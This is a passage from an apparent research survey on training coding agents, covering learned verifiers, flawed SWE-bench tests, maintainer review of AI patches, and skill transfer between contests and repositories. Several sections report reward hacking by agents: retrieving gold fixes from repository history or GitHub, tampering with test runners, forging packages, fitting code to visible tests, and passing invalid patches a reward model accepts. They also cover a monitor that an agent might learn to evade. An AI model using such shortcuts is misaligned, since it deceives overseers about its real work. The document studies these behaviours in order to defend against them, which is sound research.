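Both verifiers choose a correct patch, so they are equally good selectors here. But training with B would reinforce the two wrong attempts and strongly discourage a correct one.

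Shum and colleagues observed something similar in practice. Two early verifiers improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. As training rewards, one produced steady improvement and the other made training unstable until it collapsed. To explain the difference, they measured two further properties. One is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one:

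AUC = P(s_correct > s_wrong)

In the table, A has an AUC of 1. B ranks the correct attempt first in two of the four possible pairs, so its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. The AUCs of the two real verifiers differed by 0.095.

The other property is calibration, or how well the scores match actual success rates. If attempts with scores around 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, the verifier is overconfident by 0.3 in that range. The expected calibration error averages such gaps over ranges of scores:

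ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |success rate in range m − average score in range m|

where n_m is the number of attempts in range m and n is the total. The verifier that worked as a reward had about a third of the other's calibration error.

If an agent solves a task half the time, a verifier that gives every attempt 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but provides no training signal, because all the advantages are zero. GRPO subtracts the group average, so an equal overestimate of every attempt cancels out. Calibration errors are harmful when they vary within a group, such as when the verifier gives higher scores to attempts with confident commentary.

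Shum and colleagues calculated AUC over attempts at all 500 tasks together, so a verifier could score well by recognising which tasks are easy. That doesn't help GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task. This may explain why two verifiers with similar AUCs on attempts by the weaker Qwen coding model, 0.776 for the SWE-Gym verifier and 0.783 for SWE-RM, gave very different results when used to choose from 32 attempts. Choosing with SWE-RM solved 62.0% of tasks. Choosing with the SWE-Gym verifier solved 51.2%, slightly less than the 51.6% solved with a single attempt.

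The policy also changes during training while the verifier usually stays fixed, so a verifier can be accurate on the attempts it learned from but unreliable on those the policy writes later. Pan and colleagues found that when verifiers trained only on attempts by Claude and GPT models judged the team's own agent, selection stopped improving early, at about 22%. Verifiers trained on a mixture that included the agent's attempts reached 27%. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) also reports that models trained to score unfinished attempts can be sensitive to a change of policy or scaffold.

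Reinforcement learning makes a reward model's mistakes more harmful by steering the agent towards them. Sun and colleagues trained an agent with a version of their reward model that made predictions without reasoning first. After about 20 steps, the agent's attempts became much shorter because it had learned to submit quick, invalid patches that the reward model accepted. With a reward model that reasoned before predicting, the reward rose steadily and the attempts shortened only gradually. In a separate test with 4,000 training examples, reasoning increased the reward model's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%.

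### Comparing rewards in training

Shum and colleagues made the most direct comparison of rewards, starting from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model each time. Besides test verdicts and SWE-RM scores alone, they tried a hybrid:

- 1 + s if the patch passes the tests
- s if the agent submits a patch that fails
- s − 0.5 if the agent does not finish

where s is the SWE-RM score, from 0 to 1. A failing patch can never earn more than a passing one, whatever the verifier's opinion of it. The score mainly affects comparisons between attempts with the same verdict, including groups in which every attempt fails. In those groups nothing corrects the verifier if it prefers the wrong attempt.

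The hybrid reward led to a score of 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. SWE-RM alone produced faster progress early in training but weaker results later. The models scored as follows on four other benchmarks, the last of which measures command-line work.

| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
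|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated verifier only | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

SWE-RM alone did about as well as the tests, which is good evidence that a learned reward can replace them, given a strong verifier. The poorly calibrated verifier did far worse, although it was about as good at selecting patches. It was trained on only 5,000 attempts, all by Claude Sonnet 4, so poor calibration may not be the only reason it did worse. The hybrid gives more informative feedback and led on every benchmark, but it still requires a container and a test suite for every task.

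The closest comparison of simulated and real execution is between SWE-World and SWE-Master, which Song and colleagues trained with real containers. The two projects had several researchers in common, started from the same Qwen models, used nearly the same version of GRPO and gave the same half credit for unsubmitted patches. Both used real tests for their final scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model and feedback | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | Gain in points |
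|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, real | 57.8% | 61.4% | 3.6 |
| 32 billion parameters, simulated | 52.0% | 55.0% | 3.0 |
| 4 billion parameters, real | 27.6% | 33.4% | 5.8 |
| 4 billion parameters, simulated | 25.6% | 30.0% | 4.4 |

Simulated feedback produced roughly 80% as much gain as real execution. The comparison is imperfect because SWE-Master's supervised fine-tuning used about twice as many attempts, which gave its agents a higher starting point.

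For supervised fine-tuning alone, simulation did not reduce accuracy. Sun and colleagues collected 5,700 successful attempts with each kind of feedback, and the resulting models scored 52.2% with simulation and 51.4% with containers. A wrong prediction does less harm here because the agent can often recover from it, and because the student only imitates attempts that survive filtering and so cannot search for patches that fool the simulator.

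Some developers therefore start with feedback that doesn't require running code and use real execution later. Zhao and colleagues at Alibaba cite a supervised recipe, SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO, that begins with execution-free examples and ends with a smaller set verified by tests. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* follows its code-repair stage with reinforcement learning on real test runs. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) likewise treats execution as the main reward for resolving issues, with similarity and learned preferences as a gate. A trainer could use such a gate to reject patches that edit the wrong files and start containers only for the rest.

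## What passing tests show in a contest and in a codebase

A program that passes a good contest judge's tests almost certainly solves the problem as stated. A patch that passes a repository's hidden tests probably fixes the case in the bug report, but it may be incomplete, break something else or be code the maintainers would not accept. Failing the tests is also weaker evidence of a mistake in a repository than in a contest, because repository tests often reject correct patches.

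### How the tests differ

| | Contest problem | Repository task |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the tests | To judge programs by strangers | To check one developer's change |
| Specification | A statement that covers every permitted input | An issue, the existing code and sometimes unwritten conventions |
| Correct solutions | Many programs, whose outputs a judge can check | Many patches, which may behave differently |
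| Access to the tests | The judge runs them on a separate server | The agent may work in the container where they later run |
| Other qualities that matter | Speed and memory use, which the judge measures | Readability and fit with the design, which tests do not measure |

Contest problems and repository issues both allow many correct solutions, but two correct patches can behave differently, for example by showing different error messages, because the issue leaves such details open.

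*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) points out that the tests in a pull request are usually written to keep a bug from returning, not to catch other people's incorrect patches. The issue is written earlier and often covers less than the tests do. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* adds that developers and maintainers often work out a change in long discussions, so the description, code and tests don't always match.

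### Tests that reject correct patches

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI reports that 59.4% of the tasks had material faults in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and required implementation details that a correct patch does not need. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour that the description did not mention. Another 5.1% had other faults.

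One narrow test comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue was a request for Pylint's diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function named `get_annotation`, which the test file imports. That name does not appear in the issue, and a patch that adds the feature without a function of that name makes the test file crash before any check runs.

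One task from SymPy, the algebra library, has tests that are too wide. The original pull request fixed three issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, and its tests cover all three. The task description mentions only one, a missing root at zero. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 did not solve reliably, and faulty tests can make a task hard to solve, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher because some unaudited tasks may also have faulty tests, although those tests clearly accept some patches. The research organisation Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* had already listed overly specific tests among the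 original benchmark's faults, but three reviewers per task failed to remove many of them.

Training collections usually get less scrutiny. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two AI models audit every check in SWE-Gym's fail-to-pass tests. When either model suspected a check was too strict, both wrote alternative patches that followed the issue and ran the tests on them. On 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%), the tests rejected a patch that the audit judged reasonable.

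AI models made that judgement. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the suspect checks without seeing the models' verdicts, and in 33 cases both agreed that the issue and code left the detail open. The true rate may therefore be somewhat below 55%, but it would still be high.

### Wrong patches that pass

*SWE-bench*'s tests also accept wrong patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes two manual studies. Aleithan and colleagues examined 251 patches by a GPT-4-based agent and found that 12.75% passed the tests but were wrong. Wang, Pradel and Liu studied three systems on SWE-bench Verified and found that an average of 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong.

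*SWE-ABS* (2026) added tests in two stages to find wrong patches that had passed the original tests. The first stage added tests that run code the patch affects but the original tests miss. In the second, a model wrote plausible but wrong patches that still passed, then wrote tests to reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about 20%.

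Before running the main experiment, the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks and found that 53 had new tests that depended on particular behaviour of the gold patch. These tests could have rejected correct patches, so the team revised or removed them.

In SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues counted a passing patch as wrong only if they could show that it broke something. They looked for an input on which the original code and the gold patch gave the same result but the new patch gave a different one. One patch for pandas, a data analysis library, passed every test but ignored the existing `into` option. By this standard, 26.1% of 1,854 passing patches by a 9-billion-parameter model were wrong. Another 37.3% were uncertain, and the method does not cover incomplete fixes that break nothing.

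Liu and colleagues had an AI agent write deliberately wrong but plausible patches for 17,861 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. On 5,351 of the tasks (30%), such a patch earned full reward. This does not mean that 30% of passing patches are wrong, because a model may seldom write the wrong patches that pass.

### What maintainers would merge

Tests cannot show whether a project would want a patch. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, checked this directly in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Most of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch.

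The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR used that figure as the baseline. For example, a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 34 / 68 = 50%. On this scale, scores based on maintainers' decisions were about 24 percentage points lower than scores based on tests. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

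Some of the rejected patches did not fix the bug, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the progress came from better code quality, which the tests do not measure.

These results do not show a fixed limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, while human developers normally revise a patch after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now old. The study also covered only three projects.

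METR also had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit only because the audit looked for tests that could reject a correct patch, whereas METR reviewed particular patches, many of which were probably wrong anyway.

### The faults of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score on that benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

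An automated filter first screened the whole benchmark and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these under a researcher's supervision and classified 200 as broken. In a separate review, human engineers, five per task, classified 249 as broken. The faults included overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions and tests that accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this last fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, more often than any other, while the agents chose it for 4.1%.

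*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had warned of similar problems the day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark. The post audited every task and judged 15% to 24% unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks. The table counts each task under its main fault.

| Fault | Repaired | Discarded |
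|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or container | 228 | 19 |
| Tests check something the description omits | 119 | 22 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Description reveals the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total is 66% of the benchmark, but it is not comparable with OpenAI's 30% because it includes 223 tasks whose only specific repair was a change to the grading files, such as running fewer unrelated tests.

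One task asks for a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When the program cannot read an application's name, the hidden test expects `Sample`, but the original description led models to return `Sample.app`, and no system had solved the task. After the engineers added that the program should drop `.app`, all five systems they checked solved it. On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of 642 tasks (99.4%).

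### What faulty tests teach in training

In reinforcement learning, a false negative can teach a model to guess hidden details. One SWE-Gym task is to add a warning that pandas will stop accepting JSON text in a certain form. The issue gives no wording, but the hidden test requires the developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight rollouts, every patch added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, while four failed only because their wording differed.

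GRPO therefore makes the official wording more likely and penalizes the four patches that did what the issue asked.

Another task comes from Moto, a library that simulates Amazon's cloud services. The tests require a second operation that the issue doesn't mention. Of 40 rollouts during training, 30 made the requested change but received no reward. The only rollout that received a reward made changes beyond the requested one. Training on such tasks could encourage an agent to make changes that nobody requested.

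A false positive can teach a model to stop too early. If a patch that handles only the reported case earns a reward of 1, a complete fix earns no more. When incomplete patches pass and other attempts fail, GRPO reinforces the incomplete ones.

Filtering tasks by pass rate removes few of the errors that affect training. Zhang and colleagues found false negatives in 74% of the tasks their model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved. Trainers often remove never-solved tasks, but the faulty ones among them gave GRPO almost nothing to learn from. A pass-rate filter keeps the faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved, which produced 19.5% of the groups GRPO could learn from.

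To measure the effect, the team trained the same 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on different sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The original and audited sets were about equally difficult.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 397 tasks | SWE-bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
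| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

The audited tasks gave better results than the original ones on both benchmarks. The gains were modest and individual runs overlapped, but replacing the never-solved tasks did not improve results by a similar amount. The audit may have helped by removing misleading rewards and by replacing impossible tasks with hard ones that the model could solve.

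The last row shows no clear benefit from catching more wrong patches. However, the extra tests covered only 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives. Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for all 4,889 tasks in one experiment, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the old tests and again with the new ones. The model scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps with the new tests, but no more than 55.5% in 350 steps with the old ones. This is stronger evidence that false positives do harm, although it comes from one run with each set of tests.

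Neither experiment can fully measure the benefit, because some wrong patches pass the benchmarks' own tests. A model that learned to write complete fixes might not score any higher. The effect may be small for short functions anyway. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an experiment in which leaky tests changed the final score by only 0.20 points.

The kind of error a verifier makes can matter more than how often it makes one. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) introduced different patterns of error into the verifier for a simple task. Some only delayed learning, while others stopped progress early or made training collapse. The overall error rate did not reliably predict which would happen. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the study, false negatives mainly cause delay, while false positives can cause the more serious failures.

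### Earning the reward without the fix

An agent can also pass the tests without doing the task. Since it can run commands, it may find the developers' fix in the repository's history or on the internet. It may alter the tests or the software that runs them. It can also write code that returns the expected outputs for the tested inputs without solving the general problem.

Agents have often looked up the answer where the environment allowed it. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, which found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro. Liu and colleagues found that a Qwen agent used such shortcuts in 19 of 60 attempts on the same benchmark. After they removed the repositories' later history and blocked internet access, they found no shortcuts, and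 the share of tasks solved fell from 65% to 50%.

A model that copies an answer might still have been able to solve the task without it. Dan and colleagues found that one model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks. When they blocked the site, the model still solved 237 of them. It failed the other 114, so those earlier passes may have depended on access to the answers.

Reinforcement learning can make these shortcuts more frequent, because it rewards them like any other success. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) describes a training run at the AI company Poolside in which the score on SWE-bench Pro rose 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, without a similar jump on other benchmarks. The agent had learned to find the reference solution in the repository's history. The team blocked this shortcut, then found others.

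*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports how often the agent behaved suspiciously during training. The team had removed the later history and restricted internet access, but the agent still searched the history in 21% of attempts. It fitted its code too closely to visible tests in 30% and tampered with the evaluation software in 8%. Attempts with these behaviours passed less often than average. The agent retrieved solution material in only 4% of attempts, but 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all attempts.

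The team then added a monitor that examined each attempt and penalized suspicious steps. AI agents reviewed recent attempts for new tricks and updated the monitor during training. The table gives average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |

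The second row suggests that the agent learned to solve more tasks properly once the monitor penalized shortcuts. But the same monitor also supplied the measurement, so an agent that learned to hide a shortcut from it would appear to have improved.

Some simple precautions prevent more than others. Song and colleagues disabled two commands that display a repository's history but left internet access on so that agents could install packages. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding the whole history until grading and blocking GitHub's addresses, but acknowledges that other routes may remain. Dan and colleagues allowed connections only to the model.

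Dan and colleagues also stopped grading patches in the container where the agent had worked. A scripted agent could earn full marks there without editing any source file, by replacing the program that ran the tests. Some real agents forged missing software packages when they could not download them. The researchers now copy only the patch to a fresh container and run the tests there, which removes any changes made outside the patch. They check the patch separately for forgeries.

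Even public training collections contained such leaks. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training environments during a single run. SWE-rebench V2 had returned the names of hidden tests to the agent, and SWE-Gym had left the solution in the repository history. The paper also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that reward hacking learned in coding environments led to wider misbehaviour, including sabotage.

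Agents can cheat on contest problems too. *EvilGenie* (2025) put LiveCodeBench problems in an environment where agents could edit the test files or write in the expected answers. Its AI judge was very good at detecting clear cases of cheating, and extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Real contests guard against such cheating largely by keeping the tests on their own servers, and a trainer could do the same for many repository tasks.

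### Solutions the model has already seen

Isolation does not stop a model from using solutions it has memorised. SWE-bench's issues, discussions and fixes are public, and model developers train on the same repositories. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the SWE-bench Verified tasks, varying its approach for up to 15 turns. OpenAI found that all three could reproduce a gold patch or exact details of a task description for at least some tasks.

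Given little more than a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the task description and the two corrected lines of the Django fix for usernames ending in a newline. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced from memory a four-line change to another project, along with the exact wording of the comment beside it.

Memorised details are especially useful when a test is too narrow. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not clearly request. The model's reasoning included a note that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1. A pass on such a task can reflect memory of the project's history more than skill at fixing the bug.

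The same probes found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. But the benchmark's fixes, unlike the problems in a live contest, predate the models that Dan and colleagues tested, so memorization could have contributed to the 99.4% score.

### How far better verifiers can close the gap

Contest tests can be inadequate too, as those in CodeContests were for thousands of problems. Researchers later improved those tests without changing the problems, which was possible because a trusted solution can supply the correct output for a new input.

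A gold patch can also supply outputs for new inputs, but some of those outputs reflect the developer's choices rather than a requirement. The 53 SWE-ABS tasks had this fault. Repairing such a task often requires adding to its description.

Zhang and colleagues report that adding one sentence to the description of a Moto task raised their model's success from zero to seven of eight attempts. To check their own changes to task descriptions, Dan and colleagues asked an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch to follow the new description, and kept a change only if the engineer's program passed the hidden tests.

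Reviewing and repairing tasks takes time and does not always succeed. Dan and colleagues had engineers spend 404 hours reviewing 200 flagged tasks, about two hours per task, and discarded 89 of them. Zhang and colleagues accepted only 184 of 588 attempted repairs. AI models could reduce the work of finding faults, since Claude agreed with the final verdict on 91% of tasks without running any code, and GPT on 95%.

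OpenAI now recommends that experienced developers write new tasks to test models. Tests written for this purpose should help, but they can still be incomplete. *Veritas* (2026) examined 106 tasks with hand-written checks from the DeepSWE benchmark, which shares its name with the agent described earlier. On 36 of them, the gold patch still received full marks with one block of its changes removed.

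The Qwen team argues that no fixed verifier can remain reliable as models improve, because every test measures only part of what people want. The team had to add rules to its monitor throughout training, which supports updating verifiers regularly but doesn't show that they must fall behind the models. Stronger models can also help find faults in verifiers, as in the audits of SWE-bench Pro.

More complete tests would catch many of the patches that METR's maintainers rejected for failing to fix a bug or breaking other code. They would catch few of the patches that worked but were hard to read or did not follow the project's conventions. A contest judge can ignore readability and conventions because nobody has to maintain the program after the contest.

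## Whether skill carries over between contests and repositories

If training on contest problems also made models better at repository work, developers would need fewer repository environments, which are costly. The best way to test this is to train a model on one kind of task and measure its performance on the other before and after training. Comparisons between different models are weaker evidence because the models usually differ in much more than their contest training.

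### Scores across models

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports results on SWE-bench Verified and on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 multi-file projects that use web frameworks such as React and Django. These scores rose along with the contest ratings from one OpenAI model to the next.

| Change of model | Codeforces rating | HackerRank Astra | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
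| GPT-4o to o1-preview | +450 | +10.0 points | +8.1 points |
| o1-preview to o1 | +415 | +3.0 points | +8.6 points |
| o1 to o3 | +1,051 | not reported | +22.8 points |

OpenAI concluded that better reasoning helps with real software as well as contests. That may be right, but o1 and o3 differ in more than contest training. OpenAI used far more training compute for o3, and it has not published the mix of training tasks, which may have included repository work. Testing o1-ioi, the version of o1 with further training on code, on repository tasks would have been more informative, but OpenAI's paper gives only contest results for it.

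Other models break the pattern. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* compares four on both kinds of task.

| Model | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano, 30 billion parameters | 68.3% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 74.6% | 69.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion | 78.7% | 60.5% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, 30 billion | 87.2% | 50.2% |

Nemotron-Cascade 2 has the highest contest score but ranks third on repository tasks. The models differ in pretraining and fine-tuning data, so these scores can't isolate the effect of contest training either. They do show that a model can be excellent at contests and mediocre at repository work.

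### One model, stage by stage

*Nemotron-Cascade* comes closer to a controlled experiment. Nvidia trained two 8-billion-parameter models and one 14-billion-parameter model with the same sequence of reinforcement learning stages and tested them after each stage. The table gives the range of changes across the three models, in percentage points.

| Training stage | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified |
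|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | +9.2 to +10.6 | +2.1 to +4.3 |
| Instruction following | −1.4 to +0.4 | −0.9 to +0.1 |
| Mathematics | −0.3 to +2.2 | +0.1 to +2.3 |
| Contest programming | +2.4 to +4.1 | −0.1 to +1.0 |
| Repository repair | −0.4 to +0.4 | +3.5 to +5.6 |

The last two stages each improved the skill they trained and had little effect on the other. Training on 9,800 contest problems raised the SWE-bench score by an average of only 0.6 points, and chance could explain that. If two models each make n attempts and succeed with probability p, the standard error of the difference between their scores is at most about

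√(2p(1 − p) / n)

Each model made four attempts at each of 500 tasks, for a total of 2,000 attempts. With a success rate of about one third, the standard error of the difference between two models is 1.5 points. A one-point gain could therefore easily be noise, but a five-point gain almost certainly isn't.

The human-preference stage improved contest scores the most, although Nvidia had removed mathematics and contest problems from that stage's prompts. The team attributes this to the models becoming less wordy and repetitive, which helped them finish their reasoning within the token limit. A model can therefore improve on both contest and repository tasks without learning anything new about programming, and a transfer experiment has to rule this out.

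The order of the stages may also hide some transfer. Contest training came after mathematics training, which could already have produced any general improvement in reasoning, and SFT had covered both contests and repository repair before any of these stages began.

The SWE-bench test required little navigation. The models followed a fixed procedure, picking out the relevant files and then writing a repair in a single response, without tools. Contest training still barely helped, so a lack of practice with tools can't be the whole explanation.

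### From repositories to other tasks

Wei and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction. They trained a Llama model only on repository changes, rewarding similarity to the gold patch, and then evaluated it on tasks outside that training. They compared it with the original model and with a version fine-tuned on repair examples mixed with general coding and conversation data.

| Benchmark | Original | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
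|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, short functions | 76.2% | 73.2% | 79.9% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, code that uses libraries | 29.1% | 24.3% | 29.1% |
| CRUXEval, predicting a function's output | 61.9% | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| MATH, answer in the required format | 63.2% | 54.0% | 73.7% |
| MATH, second answer format also accepted | 70.9% | 71.7% | 73.7% |

They concluded that reinforcement learning on repository data had taught the model general reasoning skills, but the mathematics result calls for some caution. The score rose by 10.5 points under strict grading but by only 2.8 when the grader also accepted another common way of marking the answer. Most of the apparent improvement in mathematics therefore came from better compliance with the answer format.

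The programming results are mixed too. The model solved about six more of the 164 problems in HumanEval+, but its BigCodeBench score did not change. It became much better at predicting a function's output, but the fine-tuned version did too, so that gain did not depend on reinforcement learning.

None of these benchmarks contains hard contest problems. Nvidia tested its models on such problems before and after the repository stage and found almost no change. The starting models may explain the difference. The Llama model had little practice in long reasoning, so any training that encouraged it could have helped with mathematics and short programs. Nvidia's models had already learned to reason at length.

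*daVinci-Env* reports larger gains, but they are harder to interpret. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on successful repository attempts raised its HumanEval score from 61.4% to 90.5% and its score on a mathematics benchmark from 58.0% to 66.2%. Before this, the model had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions, and such a model may fail only because it doesn't answer in the expected way. A 72-billion-parameter version reached only 76.3% on HumanEval after the same kind of training, which also suggests that the scores reflect more than programming skill.

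### From single-step repair to agents

Within repository work, skills might transfer more easily between single-step repair, in which a model writes a patch in one response, and work as an agent.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes 40 to 50 steps of reinforcement learning on single-step repair, with a language model judging the patches. This raised the trained model's score from 41.9% to 44.3% in the single-step format and by one point when it worked as an agent. The Nvidia team took this as evidence that repair skill generalises to agents, but a one-point gain over four attempts per task could be due to chance.

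The team saw a similar gain in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Training on agent attempts alone gave an agent score of 48.9%, and adding single-step examples raised it to 49.9%. The chance of at least one success in four attempts rose more, from 62.8% to 65.2%. Because both experiments showed gains, a small real benefit is more likely.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, tested the idea more thoroughly. They trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model in three steps:

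- continued pretraining on about 150 billion tokens, drawn largely from repositories
- SFT on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1
- reinforcement learning on single-step bug fixing and test writing, with rewards from running the tests

They then fine-tuned the original model and the versions saved after each of the three training steps on agent attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The fully trained version adapted fastest. With 100 of these attempts, it matched the best score that the original model reached with all 5,016. With the full set, it resolved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified as an agent.

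Most of this advantage seems to come from the continued pretraining. With 200 or more agent attempts, the version that had only continued pretraining did about as well as the later ones. The version trained by reinforcement learning did worse than the one before it when no agent examples were used. Yang and colleagues suggest that it may have adapted too closely to the single-step format.

Over half of the pretraining tokens came from synthetic examples of reasoning and agent-style interaction, which the team repeated four times, so the pretraining data was not purely single-step either. The experiment is therefore good evidence that earlier repository training helps a model become an agent, but weaker evidence that single-step reinforcement learning does.

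Yang and colleagues also looked at where the extra successes arose, using three attempts at each task. They checked each patch when the agent first completed its fix, before the agent had tested it.

| Successes in 1,500 attempts | Original model | Fully trained version |
|---|---|---|
| First complete fix already correct | 484 | 605 |
| Added by later testing and revision | 94 | 113 |
| Total | 578 | 718 |

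Better first fixes account for 121 of the 140 additional successes, so the ability to write a repair seems to carry over well. The ability to improve a repair after feedback changed much less.

### General reasoning or separate skills

General reasoning skills could carry over between contests and repositories because both require a model to break down a problem, test an idea and notice when it is wrong. RiVER's gains on exact-answer problems after training on heuristic contests show that some of what a model learns can carry over, at least from one kind of contest to another.

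Checking one's own work is a plausible example of a shared skill. In contests, o3 checked a fast program against a slower one that was easier to trust. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes similar behavior in Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model, after reinforcement learning on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks. When asked to write a decompressor with no reference program available, the trained model first wrote a compressor to produce test files, so it could check that the decompressor recovered the originals.

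The opposing view is that repository work depends mainly on skills that contests hardly exercise, such as navigating a large codebase, reading unfamiliar code and working out what the writer of a short issue wants. The contest stage in Nemotron-Cascade supports this view, and so does DeepSeek-R1, which did not improve much on software engineering tasks despite its gains in contests and mathematics.

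The failures that Mehta and colleagues examined also have little to do with algorithms. Before training, the median failed attempt on one repository benchmark passed 86% of the tests for the requested change. One task listed 20 requirements for a web framework. The model built almost the whole feature but defined two functions in the wrong place, and 16 of 137 tests failed. After training, the model put both functions where the description required and passed every test.

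The training raised scores on all six benchmarks, including two that used unfamiliar scaffolds. On SWE-bench Pro, the score rose from 60.1% to 64.8%. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model had learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new knowledge. They based this on reading attempts at tasks that only the trained model solved, and this selection makes its habits look better than they are on average. They did not test the model on contests.

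Training on tasks outside software engineering can also improve repository work. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 office tasks, such as combining information from documents and spreadsheets. Its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The trained agent reread less material, added fewer lines of code, and was almost twice as likely to run a formal test.

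This result does not fully fit either view. Some of the skill that repository work requires can be learned from spreadsheet work. That skill seems to be the ability to keep track of a long task, which self-contained puzzles exercise much less. Ritchie and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they did not compare long office tasks with short ones.

Learning to reason at length may first help with both contests and repository work, with further contest practice then adding mostly contest skill. That would reconcile OpenAI's results with Nvidia's, but neither company tested it directly.

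### An experiment that could separate them

A direct test would start with four copies of one model that can already reason and use tools. Three would train with the same algorithm and amount of compute, one on contests, one on repository tasks and one on mathematics. The fourth would get no further training. Comparing the two programming copies with the mathematics copy would show whether any benefit came from programming practice or from more reinforcement learning in general, including its effect on the length of the reasoning.

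All four would then attempt new contest problems and new repository tasks. Each repository task would come in four versions that give the model different amounts of help.

| | Complete description | Original issue |
|---|---|---|
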